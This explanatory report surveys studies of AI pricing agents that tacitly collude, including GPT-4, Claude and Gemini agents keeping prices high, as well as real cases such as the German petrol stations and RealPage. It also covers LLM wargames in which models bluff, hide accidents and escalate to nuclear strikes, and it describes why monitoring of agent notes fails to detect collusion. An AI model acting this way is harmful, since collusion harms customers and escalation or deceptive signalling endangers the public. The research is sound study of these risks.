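The profit index is 0 if sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms could. Many of the experiments use a market where a product costs 1 dollar to make and customers see some difference between the brands. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 dollars and the monopoly price is 1.92 dollars. Each seller earns 22.29 dollars a round under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so a profit of 28 dollars gives an index of (28 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.50. A low index doesn't prove that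 prices are low, because sellers also lose profit when they charge more than a monopolist would.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two Q-learning programs in this market. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both programs' prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually relies more on whatever has worked best.

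The two programs reached an average index between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on their learning settings. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other immediately cut its own price, typically by about 13%, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The undercutter lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

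The programs also colluded less when they valued future profits less, much as the theory predicts. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't end it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

The main practical objection was that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every minute would take 19 months, and its prices would be mostly random at the start.

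### GPT-4 as a pricing manager

Language models don't need this training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and wrote down plans and insights for its next turn. The agents didn't know how demand worked or that their competitor was a program, and they couldn't exchange messages.

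The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they warned the agent not to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and added that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. They ran each prompt 21 times.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 dollars and the index about 0.55. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the maximum. The extra sentence about sales gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether a lower price typically sells more. A shopkeeper could easily choose the first wording without intending to keep prices high.

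Prices were also high when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. When one firm used the first prompt and its rival used the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the second prompt charged less and earned more. A company that tried both prompts against such a rival would therefore have a reason to choose the second.

### Fear of a price war

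The agents' plans sometimes included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and had it choose a price again. In 3,024 such tests, the price was about 4 cents higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers had also erased the agent's insights, which may account for some of the change but can't alone explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

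*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) takes these results to mean that the agents' written reasoning helps explain their behaviour. There is less evidence that the feared punishment was real. When one seller lowered its price by ten cents, the other lowered its own in the next round by about one cent with the first prompt and about a fifth of a cent with the second. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, not forced cuts, but responses this small would do little to deter a seller from cutting its price.

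This matters for the definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that sellers sustain with rewards and punishments, while Fish and colleagues apply it to any high prices that programs reach without being designed to. Customers pay the same either way. But if sellers merely avoid cutting prices and don't punish those that do, a competitor can undercut them profitably and keep doing so.

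The researchers also tried to make the agents less patient by telling them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans. This result is not strong evidence against the theory, because the instruction was weak. Someone who prefers money sooner may still value next week's dollar at 99 cents, and the threshold for *δ* in this market is only about 0.4.

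### Newer models, alone and in mixed markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 dollars and the profit 27.19, for an index of 0.43. Even with more capable reasoning, the sellers did not price competitively, though they seem to have colluded less successfully than the GPT-4 sellers.

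*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with little or no reasoning. In these markets, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the table shows averages for the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Price | Collusion index | Runs with stable prices |
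| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT sellers had the highest prices and the lowest index. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both sellers and customers. Similarly, in four of the all-Gemini runs, every agent opened at $3.00 and stayed there, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

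Opening prices mattered a great deal, as in the Salesforce negotiation experiment. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 dollars and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly and levelled off. After round 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 dollars while the other three stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. Because competitors so rarely responded, it could often have kept the gain, so these high prices, like GPT-4's, seem to depend partly on no seller trying such a cut.

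Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because its competitors tended to charge a few cents less and sell more. A company could therefore benefit from high prices that another company's agent had started.

### Auctions and sellers that can talk

Buyers can collude too, by bidding low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item with the same value to both. The higher bidder paid its own bid, so competition should push the price close to the full value. If the item was worth $100, agents told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits made an average profit of $11.50 each per auction, leaving the seller with about $77. Agents told instead that higher bids win more often averaged 60 cents each.

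All these agents could communicate only through their prices or bids. In a footnote, Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude. The experiment was part of Vending-Bench, a test in which models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Messages remove the hardest part of tacit collusion, because sellers can propose a price instead of hoping that the others will find it. They also leave evidence of an agreement, which a regulator could use.

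### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcement against collusion with simply telling agents not to collude. It used a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Two firms could each make two products. One firm made product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, while the other had the opposite costs. The price of each product in dollars was 100 minus half the total number of units produced.

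Under competition, each product would cost about 63 dollars and each firm would earn 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm made only its cheaper product and restricted output as a monopolist would, the price would be 70 dollars and each firm would earn 1,800 dollars. The researchers graded every run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market in this way.

In some runs the agents had no rule, and in others their prompt banned collusion, market division and restricting output. In a third group, an ordinary program watched the firms' output and applied published penalties. It began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Every round, each agent received a notice that gave both firms' status and explained how to regain good standing.

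The written ban barely lowered the average severity grade, which was 3.10 without a rule, 3.02 with the ban and 1.82 with enforcement, with 90 runs per condition. The share of runs given the most severe grade was 50% without a rule, 44% with the ban and 6% with enforcement. With the ban, GPT-5 Mini's average rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while Grok-4 Fast's fell from 3.20 to 2.40.

In theory, fines deter collusion if the chance of a fine times its size is at least the extra profit from colluding, which here is 356 dollars a round. The lowest fine would take 630 dollars of the 1,800-dollar profit, so it would have to be imposed at least 56% of the time. A fine of the whole profit would have to be imposed only 20% of the time.

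The experiment shows that agents responded to penalties, but not that customers benefited, because the grades measure specialisation and market concentration rather than prices. A firm that specialises in what it makes most cheaply isn't necessarily colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were replicating an earlier experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in which firms often settled on one supplying about 80 units and the other about 5. By the formula above, that gives a price of 57.50 dollars, lower than under competition.

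Profits raise the same doubt. Without a rule, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 dollars per run, as much as they would have earned in 28 rounds of competition. The earlier experiment lasted 50 rounds. If these runs were as long, the supposedly colluding firms earned only slightly more than half of what competing firms would have.

The enforcement program also monitored the same measures that determined the grades, and it sent the agents notices to diversify. Some of the improvement may come from agents following that advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to meet fixed thresholds while colluding in other ways.

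### Few sellers, identical models and no newcomers

Most of these markets have few sellers, and the number of sellers affects how far prices rise. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four Claude sellers colluded more successfully than these results would suggest, so there is no fixed number at which collusion ends. A popular product on a large website may have dozens of sellers, but an air route often has only two or three. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

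Mixing different language models in a market doesn't reliably protect customers. In Lee's experiment, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was much more competitive, but that result was no longer significant after Lee corrected for testing seven combinations. Mixing models made little difference in the Cournot market either. Mixing different kinds of program may protect customers better, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that prices stayed near competitive levels when language models faced Q-learning programs.

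The length of the simulations is less of a problem. Lee's all-Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds, so shops that changed their prices daily could settle in about two weeks. A more important limitation is that no new seller could enter the market in the language-model experiments. Outside the laboratory, high profits attract competitors, and a newcomer with no customers to lose has a strong reason to undercut existing sellers. Where opening a business is slow or expensive, the threat of new competitors gives weaker protection against high prices.

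The prompts may also suggest the result. Lee told the agents that they were playing a game with an unknown number of rounds, which sounds like a textbook exercise on collusion. The market comes from a well-known paper that the models may have seen in training. Fish and colleagues asked their agents to help a user who sells a product, and they varied the currency scale, so recognition is a less likely explanation for their result. But their agents still had little to consider except profit and one competitor's prices.

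*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language models could keep prices high even for identical goods, where ordinary learning algorithms usually end up competing. The models did this only when deployed in certain ways, and the paper concludes that an auditor has to examine how the agents are deployed as well as the model and the prompt.

### Why the transcripts may look innocent

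Suppose an investigator obtains the complete notes of two pricing agents. Each agent has written that it will hold its price at $2.10 and match any competitor that goes below $2.00. Neither has proposed anything to the other, and each plan is a sensible response to what the agent has seen. Together the plans keep the price high, because a firm that cuts its price will gain customers for only one round. The investigator could read all the notes and find no agreement, because the agents never made one.

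Searching the agents' writing for suspicious words doesn't reliably detect collusion. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, about 0.3%, mentioned a price war. In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" appeared in 0.1% of the GPT agents' notes, although the all-GPT markets had the highest prices. DeepSeek agents used such words most often, in 34% of their notes, and described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs that ended near the competitive level. The Gemini agents that were stuck at a price of $3.00 and losing most of their profit called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

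Asking a model whether it would collude is also unreliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said no and explained that this would be illegal and unethical. The answer may be truthful about explicit agreements, but it is little help in predicting how the same model will respond to a competitor's prices.

An investigator who can run the agents could do better by forcing one agent to cut its price in a copy of the market, as Calvano and colleagues did, and seeing whether the others punish it. The investigator could then replace the agents' plans to see which instructions keep the price high. Both tests require working copies of every firm's agent, with its prompt and stored notes, and a reasonable model of how customers respond to prices.

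## Petrol stations, rents and the law on price-setting software

The pricing experiments used invented customers. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a federal agency in real time, so that motorists can look up the cheapest fuel nearby. In 2017, software that sets fuel prices with machine learning became widely available. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study how this software affected stations' margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price.

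### Which stations had the software

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe four signs in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how often the station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market. The timing supports the method, though some stations probably changed their pricing for other reasons, such as a new manager.

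Stations that buy such software may also be better run, which could raise their margins anyway. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office that subsidises software affects many stations at once, whatever their local conditions. Using this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. The estimate would be misleading if the same head offices also changed their pricing strategy otherwise in 2017.

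### Why it took two adopters

Margins might rise because the software is better at predicting when people need petrol, rather than because competition has weakened. If so, they should also rise when the software is used by a station with no competitor nearby, or by one whose only competitor still sets its prices by hand.

In Assad and colleagues' 2021 working paper, stations that were alone in their postcode saw no significant change in margins after adopting pricing software, and neither did pairs of stations where only one adopted it. Where both adopted it, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre (€1.60 on a 50-litre tank), or about 38%. The published version also covers markets with three stations, where margins again rose only if every station adopted the software. Ershov, a co-author, put that rise at 30% in a webinar after publication, according to MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*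 (2024).

The working paper found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. By then, the stations had become more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The researchers think the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the other station always matches the cut. This pattern resembles the price wars that sustained high prices between the Q-learning programs in the laboratory.

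The timing is still hard to reconcile with those experiments. German stations changed prices about once an hour, and at that pace the Q-learning programs would have needed nearly a century to settle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern learning method that could reach a collusive outcome in about 50,000 rounds, or six years of hourly prices. Even then, undercutting was unprofitable in only 36% of the tests. Commercial programs have an advantage because developers train them on past prices and sales before a station uses them. The delay could also have another cause, such as managers taking a year to trust the software and stop overruling it.

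### What the price records can't show

The records don't show which program a station used or how it worked. Harrington (2024) says stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If both stations in a town bought the same product, they may have received pricing advice from the same source, and the study wouldn't be evidence that separate programs learned to avoid competing. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey the stations' software, partly to settle this.

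The records also don't show anyone's intent. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. A station owner could have bought the program to save work and noticed better margins a year later without ever learning why.

### One adviser for competing landlords

In the American litigation over apartment rents, competitors clearly used the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of them, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The data came from the software that landlords used to collect rent and manage leases.

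An adviser shared by several landlords can recommend a rent increase that none of them would choose alone. Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay 2,000 dollars a month. If the landlord raises the rent by 60 dollars, five tenants move to empty flats across the street. The landlord now collects 95 × 2,060 dollars, or 195,700 dollars, which is 4,300 less than before. But the building across the street gains 10,000 dollars, so the two landlords together are 5,700 dollars better off. An adviser that considers both buildings would therefore recommend an increase that it would reject if it considered only the first.

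Calder-Wang and Kim found that a shared rent-setting algorithm took competitors' profits into account, according to *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026). That paper studied batteries that sell electricity, and found that their bids moved together more closely in regions where fewer software providers dominated. The result suggests that shared software can align competitors in other industries too, though bids that move together aren't necessarily too high.

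The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that they had unlawfully shared confidential information and had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. The programs contained "guardrails", rules that overrode the model's normal calculations and tended to push rents up. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage organised. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that other providers couldn't compete without collecting similar data.

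According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage that it raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Rents nearby may also have been rising, so that figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase the software caused.

RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. This is possible in principle, because a landlord who can predict demand may cut the rent sooner on a flat that would otherwise be empty. The petrol study found a similar effect on a small scale, as stations with no local competitor lowered their highest prices after adopting software. But the government objected to the sharing of competitors' data, and a program can forecast demand without data on what competing landlords plan to charge.

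### What RealPage agreed to

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. A later filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered. Its main terms are:

- When recommending a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
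- Existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on such data may not distinguish between areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations. Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set them individually.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential data, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

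The age limit still lets a model learn how tenants generally respond to rents, but not what a particular competitor is charging now. This should make the software less useful for coordination. The limit wouldn't have changed much at the German petrol stations, where every competitor's current price was public.

Tenants brought separate class actions against RealPage and landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of those cases. Some government cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for their residents. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge cancelled the March 2027 start date for a trial in Washington,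 D.C. The settlements have cost the defendants a great deal of money but have not established whether the software broke the law.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main American rule against collusion bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Its European counterpart bans agreements and concerted practices. Charging a high price does not by itself break either rule, even if every seller charges the same price.

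It would be unfair for a court to condemn a petrol station that sees a high price across the road and decides not to undercut it. The station is behaving like any sensible business, and the court would have to say what it should have charged instead. Evidence is also a problem. Investigators can look for a message between competitors, but Clark and Ershov point out that they can't inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head and that high prices can have many causes.

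The law works well when people agree to collude and use software to do it. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online seller of posters, about £163,000 for agreeing with a competitor, GB eye, that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. Both used repricing software to keep to the agreement.

The law is less certain when competitors share an adviser. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Each customer has a contract with the software company, but a court may also want evidence of an understanding among the customers. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued over revenue software that several hotels used, and lost. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the hotels' separate licences for the software didn't restrain competition between them. RealPage faced a stronger complaint because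 its programs combined competitors' confidential data.

Separate agents that learn from public prices leave no such evidence. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own wouldn't break competition law in most countries, even if high prices followed.

Agents built on language models can also send messages. If one agent proposes a minimum price and a competitor's agent accepts, the exchange looks much like an ordinary cartel. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is liable for what its pricing algorithm does, as it would be for the actions of an employee or an outside consultant. The same should apply to an AI agent, though a court would still have to decide whether two companies had agreed on anything if nobody at either one knew about the exchange.

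### The new state laws

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data, public or not. The law bans using or supplying such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. It also makes cases easier to start, because a plaintiff must describe a plausible agreement but no longer needs to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

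New York's law, in effect since 15 December 2025, goes further but applies only to housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords. A tenant doesn't have to show that the landlords spoke to one another. RealPage challenged the law in federal court before it took effect, arguing that it restricts speech.

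Federal authorities have relied on the older law. In a 2024 court filing in another rent case, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued that landlords can fix prices by jointly using an algorithm even if they don't always follow its recommendations.

These laws do little about separate agents. If ten shops use ten different programs that all stop undercutting one another, the shops have no common algorithm and no agreement. If the programs all run on the same company's language model, California's definition of a common algorithm might cover them, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

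### Is the existing law enough?

Competition authorities have mostly said that they need no new law when companies explicitly agree to collude through algorithms. People who think existing law is sufficient can also point out that RealPage changed its software under a statute from 1890, and that tenants will receive hundreds of millions of dollars. There is less evidence that separate programs collude in real markets, and the best study can't rule out that the petrol stations shared a supplier. A ban on high prices without an agreement might also discourage companies from using software that cuts waste or fills empty flats.

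The counterargument is that RealPage was the easy case because it involved contracts, shared data and meetings, while well-designed agents at competing firms may have none of these. Clark and Ershov cite a British expert panel that said in 2019 that the law might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating by themselves.

Joseph Harrington and the economists who ran the Q-learning experiments have suggested that the law could target pricing rules instead of communication. Regulators can't see the rule a manager follows, but they can test a program with forced price cuts, as in those experiments. Authorities could then forbid rules that punish price cuts.

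It is hard to decide which pricing rules to forbid. In 2015 Shell introduced a price-matching policy at its German stations. A program that matches every cut may look like hard competition for customers, but it also means competitors gain nothing by cutting. A sensible test would probably flag responses harsher than matching, such as a steep cut that lasts until the competitor raises its price again. That test would miss programs that keep prices high simply because none of them tries a cut, as some language models did in laboratory experiments.

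The case for a general ban on tacit collusion by software seems weak for now, but the case for giving authorities access to pricing programs is much stronger. Without that access, nobody can find out whether the German result came from one adviser or from many separate learners.

### Using measures against human cartels on AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how the tools that authorities use against cartels could work on AI agents. Its proposals include penalties for agents, rewards for reporting collusion, monitoring, and changes to the market.

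Sanctions don't work well on AI agents if they target the program itself. A marketplace could ban an agent or lower its trust score, but the developer could change the model slightly and re-enter it with a clean record. Fining the company that deploys the agent avoids this problem, since a company can't copy itself as easily. But such fines again raise the question of fairness if the company neither wanted nor foresaw the collusion.

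Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which platforms lost points for charging more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared as the penalty grew. But a seller that charges the same high price as everyone else isn't above the average, so the penalty may stop sellers from leading a price increase without lowering prices that are already high.

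Of the existing tools against cartels, leniency is the least suited to pricing software. Authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will go first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, and GB eye escaped a fine by reporting its agreement with Trod. But a program that has learned not to undercut rivals may contain nothing that amounts to knowledge of a conspiracy, and its owner may be even less aware of one. Agents rewarded for accusing others might also file false reports, which would take a lot of work to check.

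Banerjee (2023) proposes a way to break up collusion that doesn't require a confession. An authority promises to protect the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs in retaliation. This makes undercutting safe, so in theory the high price collapses and the authority never has to pay. In practice, the authority would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, and the two can look identical. Idowu and colleagues also warn that sellers might take turns colluding and claiming the reward.

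Monitoring is more promising, because agents can record every message, price and tool call. But it is hard to tell how the agents would have behaved if they had been competing. Two agents may charge the same price because they are colluding, or because they run on similar models and have received the same news. The records also belong to different companies. A marketplace can inspect the agents on its own platform, but only an authority with legal powers could collect the logs of competing petrol chains.

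Market rules can discourage collusion without anyone having to prove anything about the agents. Sealed bids make it harder for bidders to notice and punish a competitor that stops colluding, and a platform could delay or combine the price data that sellers see. It might also encourage sellers to use a mixture of models, though mixing language models didn't reliably lower prices in the laboratory. The drawback of restricting data is that information useful to colluding sellers is often useful to buyers too. For example, Germany couldn't hide petrol prices from stations' pricing software without also hiding them from motorists who check prices on their phones.

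Such reforms can also backfire. In April 2026 Germany limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, to make prices more predictable for drivers. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) found that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre in the following weeks, with no significant change for diesel. The effect weakened over time, so it may not last. Over those weeks, it was still larger than the 3.2 cents that the 2021 working paper found where both stations had adopted pricing software.

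## Simulated crises between states represented by language models

Competition authorities can fine firms or change a market's rules, but nobody has that power over two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Most of the evidence on how AI agents would act for governments comes from simulations in which language models play the leaders. The models often escalate, though how often depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt.

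### The 2024 wargame

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each game used one model for all eight agents, and the researchers tested five models. Each day, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers didn't tell the agents in the prompt that this was a simulation.

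All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They made up about 7% of its actions, and it once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." For GPT-3.5 the figure was about 0.2%, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered a strike.

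### Signals and actions in Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (what it announced it would do) and an action (what it actually did). Because the two didn't have to match, Payne could measure bluffing. The models chose from 30 options, described only in words, that ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signal and action only in the next turn.

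Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels, its actions went further than its signals in 60% to 70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall.

The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. Only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move was unintended, and the opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. A government reading its own agent's transcript could have seen that the move was an accident, but the opposing government, which needed to know, would not have had access to that transcript.

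### Nuclear strikes, concessions and deadlines

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. King's College London, his university, describes the same figure as threats of nuclear strikes. Payne counted every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above that level, which may explain the difference. The true rate of use could therefore be lower than 95%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

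Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the mildest a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they did so after only four of the 28 times an opponent carried out a nuclear attack or threatened cities.

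GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Against Claude alone, it had three losses without a deadline and three wins with one. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it was cautious.

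However, the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended games, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. In two of the four stories with deadlines, the prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow the government. One said that success required decisive nuclear action, and the other that "all options must be considered". The mineral contest is better evidence for the effect of a deadline because nobody's survival was at stake. Even there, the prompt stressed that whoever was ahead at the end would take everything.

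### How the rules shaped the results

A side won by gaining enough territory, and each turn the side that took the more severe action gained some. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had crossed the threshold for nuclear use. The models didn't know the value of each option, but they could see the results of every turn. Under these rules, a restrained player will usually lose to an aggressive one, and a player who makes a concession gives up ground with no guarantee of getting anything in return. Players lost no points for civilian deaths, and there were no voters, parliaments or generals who could stop a leader. People did not play the same game, so nobody knows whether they would have been more restrained than the models.

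Two other studies included GPT-5.2 and got very different results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a contest against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. The models chose from a fixed set of answers and had nothing to win.

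| Setting | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, prompts in English | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation scenarios | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game has many turns and Payne's figures may include threats. But they range from almost zero to 100%, which suggests that the setting matters at least as much as the model.

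Even in the calmest of these settings, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers to the escalation scenarios, depending on the model. They were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate in the English runs to 93%. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

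This sensitivity can also help reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the 2024 wargame with one small model. When they asked the agents to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. But all eight countries received this instruction, and the researchers didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained while its opponents weren't, and it lost every time. A government might therefore want proof that the other side's agent had received the same instruction.

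### A game of chicken

The difficulty of providing such proof is part of a wider problem, which a game of chicken can illustrate. Two governments, A and B, each decide whether to yield or stand firm. The table shows A's result first and B's second.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose B stands firm with probability *p*. If A yields, it gets −*p* on average. If A stands firm, it gets (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. The two payoffs are equal when *p* is one tenth. If each government stands firm one time in ten, neither can do better by changing its own strategy. Both then stand firm one time in a hundred, and each loses 0.1 points on average.

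Now suppose A hands the decision to an agent that can't yield, and B finds out before it has to choose. B will yield, because losing 1 point is better than losing 10. This makes such an agent attractive to both governments. But if both install one before learning about the other's, disaster is certain. Both would be better off promising not to use these agents, but neither can rely on the other's promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

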